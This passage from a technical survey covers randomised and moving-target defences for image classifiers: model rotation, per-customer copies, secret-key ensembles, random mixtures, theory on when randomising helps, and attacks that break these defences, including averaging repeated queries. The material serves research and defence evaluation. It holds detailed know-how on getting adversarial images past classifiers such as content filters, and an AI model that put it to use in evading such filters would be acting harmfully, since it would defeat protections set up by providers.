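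To test the rotation itself, Amich and Eshete ran SPSA to completion against the first pool and then tried the successful examples on the next four. On MNIST about 87% of them stopped working, although SPSA had produced few successful examples to begin with. On CIFAR-10 only about 21% stopped working, so an attacker could keep using most of them after a renewal. An attack that a renewal interrupts probably keeps much of its progress too.

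Many adversarial examples survive a renewal, probably because every pool descends from the same base model. When the students had no adversarial training, 78% of the SPSA examples that fooled one CIFAR-10 student also fooled another in the same pool, nearly the same share as survived a renewal. Retraining all the students on identical images raised the 78% to 84%, so the shifted and rotated training sets helped only a little. Rotation would presumably help more if the provider trained each pool from scratch, but that takes longer, so each pool would stay in use longer.

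*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) kept the same renewal process but changed how the system picks a student. A detector measures how far each input lies from the training data and sends unusual ones to the adversarially trained students. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under SPSA rose to 70.1% with a cautious threshold and 75.1% with a stricter one. The stricter threshold lowered clean accuracy from 83.3% to 79.4%, because it also diverted more ordinary images. None of the attacks was designed to stay below the detector's threshold, as an adaptive attack would be.

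A provider can also switch models when it notices an attack, rather than on a schedule. This requires a few spare models that are about as accurate as the current one, a collection statisticians call a Rashomon set. Attacks transferred poorly between the ten animal classifiers described earlier, which is encouraging, but those were white-box attacks aimed at a single model. The CIFAR-10 results for Morphence show that examples made by querying can transfer much better. Switching on demand also doesn't stop attacks that the provider fails to notice, and each model put into service exposes a little more about the training data.

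### Giving customers different copies

Replacing a model affects everyone at once. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, proposed instead that a company train several models for the same task and hand them out at random, one per customer. They assume an attacker who has the full weights of one copy, perhaps from buying the product, and wants to fool other people's copies. The attacker will break the copy in hand. The aim is to make the result useless elsewhere, and the training works towards this directly by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

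$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\max\big(L_i(x+\epsilon\,\nabla_x L_j,\;y)-L_i(x,y),\;0\big).$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss of copy $i$ on image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and $\epsilon\,\nabla_x L_j$ is a step in the direction that raises the loss of copy $j$ fastest. The penalty grows if that step also raises the loss of copy $i$. A second version of the penalty imitates attacks that use only the sign of each gradient component. A third term pushes the copies' gradients to point in different directions.

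The directional term does little by itself. With three copies and only the directional term, the other copies classified 21% of the adversarial examples correctly. With only the transfer penalties, they classified 85.9% correctly, and with both, 96.2%. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest that two copies can share adversarial examples even when their gradients are at right angles, because the loss is curved and more than one direction can raise it. In the final recipe, they use the directional term for about the first eight passes through the data and then drop it.

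If there are $n$ copies and a share $t$ of adversarial examples transfers from one to another, an attacker with one copy fools a random customer with probability

$$\frac{1}{n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,t ,$$

assuming that attacks on the copy in hand always succeed. More copies reduce the first term. They also make training harder, which raises $t$. The next table shows both effects on CIFAR-10. Projected gradient descent is a white-box attack that takes many small steps (20 here), and the high-confidence Carlini–Wagner attack pushes images well past the boundary so that they transfer better. "All copies" includes the one that the attacker holds.

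| Set of models | Clean accuracy | Gradient descent, other copies | Gradient descent, all copies | High-confidence, other copies | High-confidence, all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 94.1% | 95.8% | 63.9% | 89.5% | 59.7% |
| 5 copies | 93.7% | 93.8% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 63.7% |
| 8 copies | 93.5% | 89.9% | 78.7% | 79.1% | 69.2% |
| 3 models with ordinary adversarial training | 85.2% | 59.0% | 54.5% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

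These transfer rates are very low, and clean accuracy barely drops. With three copies, however, the other copies correctly classified 98.6% of the images from a one-step attack, which is oddly higher than their 94.1% on clean images. The test may have left out images that the copies already got wrong. Or the attacker's changes, which depend on the correct label, may reveal that label, and the copies may have learned in training to use this information. If so, part of the resistance would apply only to attacks like those used in training. The high-confidence attack was not among those, and its results vary a lot from one pair of copies to another.

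The defence weakens as the attacker collects copies. Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked the averaged output of several copies from a set of four. The attack cut the accuracy of every copy in the average to almost zero, but the copies left out still classified more than 90% of the images correctly. If each customer gets one of eight copies at random, an attacker would need about five purchases on average to hold half of them and about 22 to hold all eight, which is cheap if the product is a phone app but expensive if it is a car.

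When each customer has a separate copy of the model, every query from one account goes to the same copy. An attacker who can only send queries therefore faces a fixed model, and the Square Attack would run against it as usual. Separate copies help only if the attacker has to develop an attack on one copy and use it on another. They don't stop someone from getting a banned picture past the filter on their own account, because the copy that answers their test queries is also the target.

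### Hiding how the classes were split

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, serve one ensemble and keep secret a random choice made while building it. The ensemble has $M$ binary classifiers. For each classifier, the provider assigns every class to one of two groups by coin toss, then trains the classifier to tell the groups apart. One classifier might separate cats, ships and frogs from everything else. A class's code is the list of its groups, one per classifier. To label an image, the server picks the class whose code is nearest to the $M$ outputs, or declines to answer if that code differs from the outputs in a fraction $r$ or more of places.

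Suppose $M = 200$ and $r = 0.1$. The codes for "cat" and "ship" agree in about 100 places by chance. To turn a cat into a ship, an attacker has to match the ship's code in more than 180 places, so they must flip more than 80 of the 100 classifiers that separate the two. They have to do this without knowing which classifiers those are and without disturbing the rest.

The security argument rests on an assumption about a single classifier that the attacker cannot query. Let $f_z$ be a classifier trained with random groups $z$ that put the true class and the attacker's target class on opposite sides. The assumption is that for any allowed change $\rho$ to the image and any positive $c$, once the number of classes $N$ is large enough,

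$$\Pr_z\big[f_z(x+\rho)\neq f_z(x)\big] \le 1-\frac{1}{N^c}.$$

In words, no change flips such a classifier almost regardless of how the other classes fell. Shi and colleagues don't prove this. They prove that a small failure rate for one classifier adds up to a large one for the ensemble. If each attempted flip fails with probability at least $\delta$, and $r$ is below $\delta/2$, the chance of reaching a given wrong class is at most

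$$\exp\!\Big(-2M\big(\tfrac{\delta}{2}-r\big)^2\Big).$$

In the example, $\delta = 0.4$ gives a bound of 1.8%. The condition on $r$ is hard to meet because $r$ must also exceed the classifiers' ordinary error rate, or the server will refuse too many legitimate queries. Adversarial training usually raises that error rate, so it works poorly with this design.

Shi and colleagues argue that queries don't help the attacker much, because any one classifier rarely changes the ensemble's answer, so the answers reveal almost nothing about that classifier. An attack that beat the whole ensemble would then also beat a single classifier that nobody had queried, which the assumption rules out. The proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries before seeing any answer. That excludes the Square Attack, boundary walks and every other attack that uses the last reply to choose its next query. The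 argument also treats all possible outputs of the $M$ classifiers as equally likely. But a recognisable cat produces outputs close to the code for the cat class, so some images will sit right at the threshold, where one classifier can change the answer. The guarantee therefore looks weaker than stated.

Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 by training 40 classifiers with random groupings of the classes and attacking them with examples made for an ordinary ten-class model. The assumption held for most pairs of classes, but frogs were an exception. Many images could be pushed towards "frog" whichever group the frogs were in, apparently because the networks learn to detect frogs separately from the other classes in their group. A harder test would have searched for changes that flip many random groupings at once. CIFAR-10 also has only ten classes, and the guarantee improves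 as classes are added.

### Giving each member a secret key

*A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2024) describes a defence that divides each image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and uses a secret key to shuffle the values within each block. Each model in the ensemble trains on images shuffled with its own key. Vision transformers suit this method because they also process images in blocks. The server shuffles each incoming image separately with each of the four models' keys, runs all four models, and averages three or four of their outputs, chosen at random.

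The keys are meant to stop an attacker who has the model's weights, and they did so while they stayed secret. Under a strong white-box attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 98.2% with no keys leaked and 95.7% with one, but fell to 27.9% with two and 0.3% with all four.

The keys did not protect the models against an attacker who sends queries. The Square Attack reduced a single keyed model to 0.4% accuracy and a fixed average of four keyed models to 1.5%. This is expected because the server applies the keys itself. The attacker can send a normal image and see how the answer changes, with the shuffling acting as just another part of the model. When the server chose three or four outputs at random, accuracy under the same attack rose to 76.5%. On ImageNet it rose from 7.4% to 67.0%. All of the protection came from the fresh random draw, even though four members allow only five different combinations.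 The tests did not include an attacker who repeats queries to average out that draw.

### How well attacks transfer

A low transfer rate for one attack doesn't guarantee a low rate for another. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's comparison set of adversarially trained models, an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack on one model left the others 74.1% accurate, while the high-confidence version left them 8.3% accurate. Attacks that barely cross one model's decision boundary transfer worst, so a defence tested only on those will look stronger than it is.

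*Ares* (Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues, 2022) tested a moving-target defence in a simulated contest. In each round, the defender picks a model at random and the attacker receives its exact gradient, takes one step and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On CIFAR-10, successful attacks took a little over two rounds on average against a single ordinary network and 4.6 against three ordinary networks with different architectures. They took 9.7 rounds against three adversarially trained networks and about 8.4 against one. Adding an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one weakened the defence, because the attack could succeed as soon as the ordinary network was picked.

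Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the models having similar gradients, so that a step against one model also helps against the next. When they compared the changes to the image across two architectures, the cosine similarities were 0.83 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. However, they used one image per experiment and seem to have compared the total change since the start, which includes earlier steps that both models share. They propose training the models to have more varied gradients. Abdelnabi and Fritz's results suggest that this training would have to penalise attacks that transfer between models as well as gradients that point the same way. The contest gave the attacker far more information per round than a query does, so the round counts are a poor guide to how many queries a black-box attacker would need.

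*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest early test of defences against black-box attackers who train substitute models. It covers nine published defences, tested on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing. The attacker trained each substitute on between 1% and 100% of the original training images, then attacked it with six white-box methods. Seven of the nine defences improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network.

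None of the nine rotated its models or gave customers separate copies, but two resemble the designs with secrets. One gives each class a code, as Shi and colleagues do. In the other, several classifiers each apply their own secret transformation to the image, and the system flags the input as adversarial unless they all agree. Secrecy offers limited protection against this kind of attack because the substitute is trained on the defended model's answers, which already include the secret's effect.

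## How much randomising over models can gain in principle

Suppose an attacker knows everything about an ensemble, including every member's weights, except which member will be randomly chosen to answer the next query. Any robustness that remains comes from the randomising, not from keeping the models secret.

Let member $i$ answer with probability $\alpha_i$. Researchers call such a random choice a mixture. For an image $x$ with the right label $y$, its robust accuracy is

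$$A(x)=\min_{\delta}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\big[f_i(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $\delta$ runs over the allowed changes and the bracket counts 1 if member $i$ is still right and 0 if not. The attacker has to commit to one change before the draw, and picks the one that leaves the least probability on members that still answer correctly. Most of the theorems use the adversarial risk, which is one minus this accuracy, averaged over images.

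The formula also covers random subsets. The average of any five models is a fixed classifier, so drawing five from ten without replacement is a random choice among 252 classifiers. Many of these classifiers share most of their models, so one change to an input will often fool many of them at once.

### A three-model example

If three models each answer a third of the time and all three label a photograph correctly, the scores depend on how many of the models the attacker can fool with one change to the photograph.

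| What one change can do | Random choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Fool one model, never two | 2/3 | 1 |
| Fool two models, never all three | 1/3 | 0 |
| Fool all three | 0 | 0 |

The zero for the vote in the middle row assumes that the two fooled models agree on the wrong label.

Voting is better when the attacker can fool only a minority of the models, since a random choice sometimes picks the fooled one, but randomising is better when the attacker can fool a majority but not all of them. If a share $a$ of photographs is in the top row and a share $b$ in the middle row, they add $\tfrac{2}{3}a+\tfrac{1}{3}b$ to the accuracy of the random choice and $a$ to that of the vote. Randomising is therefore more accurate when $b>a$. A provider whose models rarely share a weakness should let them vote, at least against an attacker who already has the weights.

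### The case for randomising

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks one change for each image. The attacker incurs a small penalty, either for each image altered or for the size of the changes. With this penalty, no pair of fixed strategies is stable. The best attack moves images near the decision boundary across it or just up to it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the strip they came from, which creates a new boundary with new images close to it.

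They then proved that mixing any fixed classifier $h_1$ with $h_2$, the defender's best reply to the optimal attack on $h_1$, can give a strictly lower penalised risk than $h_1$ alone. This holds when $h_1$ is used with any probability $\alpha$ between $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ and 1, and $h_2$ is used otherwise, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and lies between 0 and 1.

The practical version, boosted adversarial training, starts with an adversarially trained model and then trains a second model in the ordinary way on adversarial examples made against the first. On CIFAR-10, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.031, Pinot and colleagues measured 55% accuracy under attack when the second model answered 20% of the time, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model.

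The attacker in the earlier work could not randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise and proved that the game then has no duality gap, meaning that its value is the same whichever side commits first. Approximately stable strategies therefore always exist. This settles a theoretical question that the earlier work left open, but a provider can't use it to estimate how much accuracy to expect.

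### An attack that reversed the result

The measured gain disappeared under a better attack. Pinot and colleagues had tested their mixture by following the gradient of the loss averaged over both models. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that for linear classifiers this amounts to attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble. Suppose one model's boundary lies just north of the image and the other's just east, both barely within the size limit. A step north fools one model and a step east fools the other. The averaged gradient points north-east, and a step of the same length in that direction reaches neither boundary. The evaluator concludes that the mixture resisted, although a step north or a step east would have fooled it half the time.

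The ARC attack goes through the members one at a time and keeps a change to the image only if it doesn't raise the mixture's accuracy. For linear classifiers with two classes, ARC provably finds an adversarial example whenever one exists and all members classify the original image correctly.

On CIFAR-10, with small ResNet-20 networks, a single adversarially trained model scored 45.7%. The mixture made by boosted adversarial training scored 61.1% under the averaged-gradient attack but only 40.7% under ARC, which is worse than the single model. Running the averaged-gradient attack from ten random starting points didn't expose the problem and left the mixture with slightly higher accuracy. The result was similar on ImageNet, where the single model scored 24.3% and the mixture scored 35.9% under the averaged-gradient attack and 19.5% under ARC.

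Simple arithmetic shows that the 61.1% could not have been right. As Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out, this recipe leaves the second model with no robustness of its own. The robust model answered about 90% of the time. On the 54.3% of images where the attacker can fool it, they do so, which leaves at most a 10% chance of a right answer. On the other 45.7% they fool the second model instead, which leaves 90%. The mixture's accuracy is therefore at most

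$$0.543\times 0.1+0.457\times 0.9\approx 46.6\%.$$

The mixture scored 40.7% when measured with ARC, close to the 41.1% (nine-tenths of 45.7%) it would score if its second model never gave a right answer under attack.

The 2022 paper also tested three models from DVERGE, a method that trains ensemble members to have different weaknesses. Each model correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others. A random choice among the three was 43.4% accurate under the averaged-gradient attack and 14.9% accurate under ARC. Under ARC, an average of about 2.6 of the three models therefore misclassified the same altered image. An attack on one model may transfer poorly because it isn't designed to find a change that fools the others too. The same caution applies to the low transfer rates that Abdelnabi and Fritz measured between customers' copies.

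### When a mixture beats its members

After breaking the existing mixtures, Dbouk and Shanbhag worked out when randomising can help at all. Let two models have adversarial risks $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$, and let $p$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. A mixture beats the better model if and only if

$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2| .$$

The best split is then exactly half and half, with a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p)$. If the condition fails, no split beats using the stronger model alone. A 90/10 split is never the only best choice, which was another sign that the earlier tests were flawed. With three models, the best split is always one of ten candidates, such as equal thirds or a half and two quarters. These results hold for any kind of classifier, any number of classes and almost any set of allowed changes, but they assume that the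 attacker faces no penalty.

For larger ensembles, sort the risks from lowest to highest. No mixture can then have a risk below

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k}.$$

Five models that each fail on 58% of images could in principle form a mixture that fails on only 11.6%, if no change to an image fooled more than one of them. Real ensembles fall far short of this. In the 2023 experiments on CIFAR-10, a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 kept 42.0% accuracy under the ARC attack, and a mixture of five such models trained from different random starts kept 45.8%. BARRE, the training method the paper introduced, reached 47.4% by adding models one at a time and training each on attacks against the whole mixture so far.

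Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, gave an exact account of the gain for mixtures of any size. For each image, add up the probabilities of all members that the attacker can fool separately, then subtract the largest total that one change can fool together. They call the difference the matching penny gap, after a game in which each player tries to outguess the other. The risk of the mixture is the average risk of its members minus the average gap:

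$$R(\text{mixture})=\sum_i \alpha_i R(f_i)-\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}].$$

In the three-model example, if the attacker can fool each model separately, the gap is 2/3, 1/3 or 0. Each model alone then scores zero, so the random choice's score equals the gap. A mixture beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average risk and the best member's risk. Adding a weak model is therefore worthwhile only if its weaknesses differ enough from the others' to make up for its higher risk.

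### When a fixed rule does as well

A mixture can be more robust than each of its members without being more robust than every fixed rule a provider could build from them. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, for problems with two classes, some threshold vote is always at least as robust as the mixture. A threshold vote gives one of the two labels only if the members choosing it have enough of the total weight, which need not be half.

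Suppose that three models sort images into harmful and harmless, that half the images are of each kind, and that the attacker can fool any two models on any image but never all three. The random choice scores 1/3 and a majority vote scores 0, as in the table. If the system instead calls an image harmful when at least one model does, the attacker can no longer get a harmful image through but can make any harmless image look harmful, so this rule scores 1/2. The opposite rule, which requires all three models to agree that an image is harmful, also scores 1/2. The average over these three threshold votes is 1/3, the same as the random choice. The general proof uses the same averaging. The risk of the mixture equals the average risk of its threshold votes, so at least one of them must do as well as the mixture or better.

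This is consistent with the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, even though both results concern two classes, because they assume different penalties for the attacker. The threshold theorem assumes an attacker who can alter every image without penalty. Pinot and colleagues allow mixing weights from $\max(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ to 1, and this range shrinks to nothing as the penalty goes to zero, so their theorem doesn't apply to that attacker.

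Dbouk and Shanbhag's conditions are consistent with both, because they compare a mixture only with its own members. In a small example in the 2023 paper by Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, no straight-line classifier has a risk below 1/3, but an even mixture of two has a risk of 1/4. Some threshold vote of the two does at least as well, but its boundary is not a straight line. Randomising over a family of two-class classifiers gains nothing if the family already contains every such combination of its members.

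With three or more classes, randomising can beat every fixed classifier. Suppose there is one photograph each of a cat, a dog and a fox. The attacker can turn any two of them into the same blurred picture, but can't turn all three into one picture. A fixed classifier must give each blurred picture a single label. To protect the cat, it has to label both of the cat's blurred pictures "cat", which leaves the dog and the fox unprotected, so it can protect at most one photograph in three. A provider could instead switch at random between two classifiers. One labels the cat-dog picture "cat", the dog-fox picture "dog" and the fox-cat picture "fox", while the other labels them "dog", "fox" and "cat". Each photograph then gets the right label half the time, whatever the attacker does, although the attacker could fool either classifier alone on every photograph.

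*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs several data distributions in which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable risk, and identifies three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen. Photographs of different classes are seldom similar enough for changes within the usual limits to make them identical, so the gain from randomising is probably small for ordinary image classifiers.

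A provider can also make the random draws in advance and store them. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) analyses a fixed classifier that takes a majority vote over $t$ stored draws. If $t$ is at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of changes the attacker can make, the fixed classifier's adversarial loss is, with high probability, closely related to that of the random one. This can take many draws. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and if each can move by up to 8 steps out of 255 in either direction, the logarithm is about 8,700. The two losses can also differ, since a majority vote can turn a two-thirds chance of error into a certain error.

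A fixed vote runs every member of the ensemble on each query, while a random choice runs only one. In the 2023 experiments by Dbouk and Shanbhag, a random choice among four ResNet-18 networks scored 52.1% on CIFAR-10 under attack, using a quarter of the computation of a fixed average of four networks trained to be averaged, which scored 52.2%. Against a white-box attacker, this saving may be the best practical reason to randomise.

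### Stronger attacks on mixtures

All of these measured accuracies are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. *Lattice Climber Attack* (Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025) proved that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with two classes, so probably no method is both fast and always optimal. The difficulty comes from the number of groups of members that an attack might fool together, which rises from seven with three members to 1,023 with ten.

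Their attack starts with one member and tries to add the others one at a time, keeping those it can fool together. Against five adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, it left 42.7% accuracy, compared with 47.2% for the averaged-gradient attack and 49.2% for ARC. But it was weaker against eight models trained to have dissimilar gradients, where it left 15.9% accuracy and the averaged-gradient attack left 3.9%. An evaluator who runs only one of these attacks can therefore greatly overestimate robustness.

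The three researchers conclude that mixtures often do no better than a single model, which may be slightly too harsh. They compare a BARRE mixture of five models, which kept 46.1% accuracy under their attack, with a single model from the 2022 paper that scored 45.7%. But the single model trained alongside that mixture scored only 42.0%, so the mixture may still have an advantage of a few points.

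### How randomness can flatter an evaluation

Attacks that follow gradients fail when a defence masks the gradients, so that the local gradient no longer points usefully towards the nearest adversarial example. Randomness alone can mask gradients, because each gradient comes from a different draw and successive steps partly cancel. Attackers usually respond by averaging the gradient over many draws, but ARC shows that averaging can also mislead.

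Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier and trained only the new network, with a small learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The new network barely changed the images but made the gradients almost useless to an attacker. They then combined three such models in an ensemble that picked one at random each time. The table shows the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10, using classifiers that had already had mild adversarial training. The first two rows use AutoAttack, a standard package that combines gradient attacks with the Square Attack. The adaptive attack bypassed the front networks and generated its adversarial examples using only the classifiers behind them.

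| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gradient attacks and Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The front network stopped the gradient attacks and the random choice stopped the Square Attack, so accuracy under the full standard attack package was 90.8%. Someone who ran only that package would have concluded that the classifier was among the most robust ever built. Against the adaptive attack, however, the random choice added three percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

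A defence called *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* also lost most of its apparent robustness under adaptive attacks. It gives a single network randomly altered copies of the image at several resolutions and combines the predictions of several of the network's layers with an unusual voting rule. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that AutoAttack left it with 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Adaptive attacks reduced these figures to 11% and 14%. Both the randomness and the voting rule had masked the gradients. The attack used in the original evaluation also failed a simple test. Zhang and colleagues modified the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time.

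Attacks can contain errors too. An earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the defence look weaker than it was. The figures above come from the corrected version.

### What this means for an attacker limited to queries

The theorems and the attacks that broke these defences all assume a white-box attacker who also knows how often each member answers. Such an attacker could choose any input change that a black-box attacker can, so a mixture's average accuracy against a black-box attacker can't fall below its true robust accuracy. But the theory doesn't predict how many queries a black-box attacker needs to push accuracy down that far, because it leaves out the noise that drawing members at random adds to the answers.

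The gap between the two can be very large. Boytsov and colleagues also tested ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with no front network and no adversarial training. Under the Square Attack, a single network had 1% accuracy and a random choice among three had 76%. Under a white-box gradient attack, the single network had 0% and the random choice 2%. The random choice removed almost none of the shared weaknesses, but it made them much harder to find by comparing answers. Vo's results against the Square Attack are probably evidence of the same kind. The ImageNet figures show no such gain for plain ResNet-18 networks, but the ensemble's row is identical to the single model's, which may be a copying mistake. With front networks, accuracy under the Square Attack rose from 2% to 48%.

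This difference depends on the attacker not knowing the member models. An attacker who trains good substitutes for them can search for a change that fools all the substitutes and may also fool the members, which brings robust accuracy closer to the white-box floor. The formula for robust accuracy also counts a change that fools one member in three as a third of a success, but an attacker who can resend the same image until the provider happens to draw a member it fools will do better.

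## Repeating queries to average out the randomness

Repeating each query and averaging the replies can weaken any randomised defence, whether the server draws models at random or adds noise to a single one. The average approaches a fixed mean over every draw the server could make. This mean changes with the input much as an ordinary model's score does.

### How many repeats the attacker needs

Let each answer give the margin with noise of variance $v$, which in random subset serving comes from the choice of members. Averaging $n$ independent repeats divides the variance by $n$. The attacker compares two inputs, each averaged over $n$ repeats, so the noise in the difference has variance $2v/n$. If the true margins differ by $d$, the signal-to-noise ratio is

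$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2v/n}}, \qquad\text{which reaches 1 at}\qquad n=\frac{2v}{d^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with five members drawn from ten, $v = 0.05$ and $d = 0.05$, so $n = 40$. The attacker then reads the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, compared with 56% without repeats. The defence multiplies the number of queries by about 40, so the Square Attack's 134 queries become about 5,400. That exceeds a cap of 1,000 queries but otherwise doesn't stop the attack.

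The multiplier depends on how noisy the answers are. It is 200 if a single member answers and 25 if eight do. Because $v$ grows with the square of the members' disagreement, doubling the disagreement makes the attacker send four times as many repeats.

The figure of 40 is only a guide, and it can be wrong in either direction. A search attack can make progress even if it misreads many comparisons. Suppose that a share $g$ of the changes it tries lower the margin by $d$ and the rest raise it by $d$. If the attacker misreads a share $e$ of the comparisons, the average progress per comparison is

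$$g(1-e)\,d-(1-g)\,e\,d=(g-e)\,d .$$

Without repeats, $e$ is 44%. If half of the changes are good, the attack still advances at about an eighth of its normal speed, so the attacker can make eight times as many comparisons instead of averaging. This assumes that the attack takes fresh readings for each comparison rather than keeping the lowest one so far. If only one change in ten is good, the attack goes backwards unless $e$ is below 10%, which takes about 66 repeats.

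Larger steps also help the attacker, up to a point. Doubling the step roughly doubles the signal $d$, which cuts the repeats needed to about a quarter, until the step becomes too large to measure the local slope. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports both effects on a CIFAR-10 model that adds noise to its inputs. Under a natural evolution strategies attack, the model's accuracy was 93.4% with a step of 0.001, 88.0% with a step of 0.1 and 93.6% with a step of 0.2.

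### Why the cost does not grow exponentially

Vo expected far more protection than a factor of 40. Vo estimated the chance that a sequence of queries would succeed as $1/K^T$, where $K$ is the number of models and $T$ is the number of queries that the attack would need against one model. With ten models and 134 queries, that is one in $10^{134}$, yet the attack often succeeded in Vo's CIFAR-10 tests, even without averaging.

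The formula gives the chance that one particular sequence of models answers the $T$ queries, for example that the third model answers all of them. The attacker doesn't need a particular sequence, because replies from any mixture of models are useful as long as the average over the members has a slope the attacker can follow. The attack then takes about $nT$ queries, or 5,400 in the example. If no allowed change can fool the average, repeating queries won't help, but that protection comes from the robustness of the ensemble, not from the number of possible sequences.

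*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, warns that an exponentially large set of random choices may not make an attack exponentially harder, because an adversarial example that works on a moderate number of them often works on new ones too.

### What tests with averaging found

Researchers call the averaging attack expectation over transformation. A white-box attacker averages the gradient over $m$ random draws before each step:

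$$x_{i+1}=x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f_{\theta_j}(x_i),y\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is one draw of the defence's randomness, $\ell$ is the loss the attacker wants to raise and $\alpha$ is the step size. A black-box attacker sends each query several times and averages the scores. The measurements below are from single models with added noise, but averaging should work the same way on random subsets.

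Nguyen and colleagues tested ten repeats per query on a ResNet-50 trained for CIFAR-10. The table compares accuracy under attack with and without repeats, at 10,000 queries in total, though the noise levels differed slightly between the two. SignHunter is a score-based attack that searches over the signs of the changes to the image.

| Attack | Noise on inputs, no repeats | Noise on inputs, ten repeats | Noise inside the network, no repeats | Noise inside the network, ten repeats |
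|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 48.8% | 13.3% | 52.8% | 21.1% |
| SignHunter | 26.0% | 9.4% | 30.6% | 11.3% |
| Natural evolution strategies | 85.4% | 90.7% | 86.2% | 90.4% |

Averaging made the two search attacks much stronger with the same total number of queries. It made natural evolution strategies weaker, probably because that attack already averages over many random directions. Repeating each query ten times reduced the noise in its measurements but left it with a tenth as many steps.

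*Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) has the most detailed recent measurements. It proposes multiplying a model's raw scores by a random factor, which leaves the label unchanged, and compares this with three kinds of added noise. The next table shows the Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Without a defence, the attack succeeded every time and took 115 queries on average.

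| Defence | No repeats | 10 repeats | 25 repeats | 50 repeats | 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on inputs | 89.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% |
| Noise inside the network | 70.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 86.6% | 83.9% |
| Noise on raw scores | 66.2% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 88.9% | 84.4% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 72.2% | 74.1% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 70.1% | 73.2% |

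The attacker's success against the three kinds of noise peaks at 25 or 50 repeats and then falls, because 100 repeats leave only 100 comparisons. The widest random factor looks best against an attacker who doesn't average, but it loses most of that advantage at 25 repeats.

If every failed attempt uses the full 10,000 queries, the most query-efficient attack in each row took roughly 13 to 44 times as many queries per success as the attack on the undefended model. The derivation's factor of 40 lies within this range, but the agreement is partly luck because $v$ and $d$ came from a made-up example.

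It is unclear why ten repeats barely helped here but helped a great deal in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues. The jump from 42.5% to 75.7% in the last row is also hard to explain by averaging alone. The tests with ten repeats used a different sample of images, and other settings may have changed too.

Averaging repeated queries helps an attacker only when the defence is random. Javeri and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a vision transformer, against their own defence, which distorts the scores in the same way each time. Repeating each query ten times lowered the Square Attack's success rate from 33.8% to 24.0%, presumably because the extra queries returned identical answers. However, an attacker who understands a fixed distortion can search around it. *Random Logit Scaling* describes an attack that does this to an earlier fixed defence, raising the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 45.8%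 to 81.4% with an average of about 2,900 queries.

White-box attackers also gain from averaging. *DRIFT* (2025) measured a randomised defence's accuracy as the attacker averaged more gradients per step. Increasing the number from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by 5.8 points when each pixel value could change by up to 1/255, and by about 19 points at limits of 4/255 to 8/255. An evaluation that averages only a few gradients per step can therefore overstate robustness considerably.

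### Attacks that average without repeating

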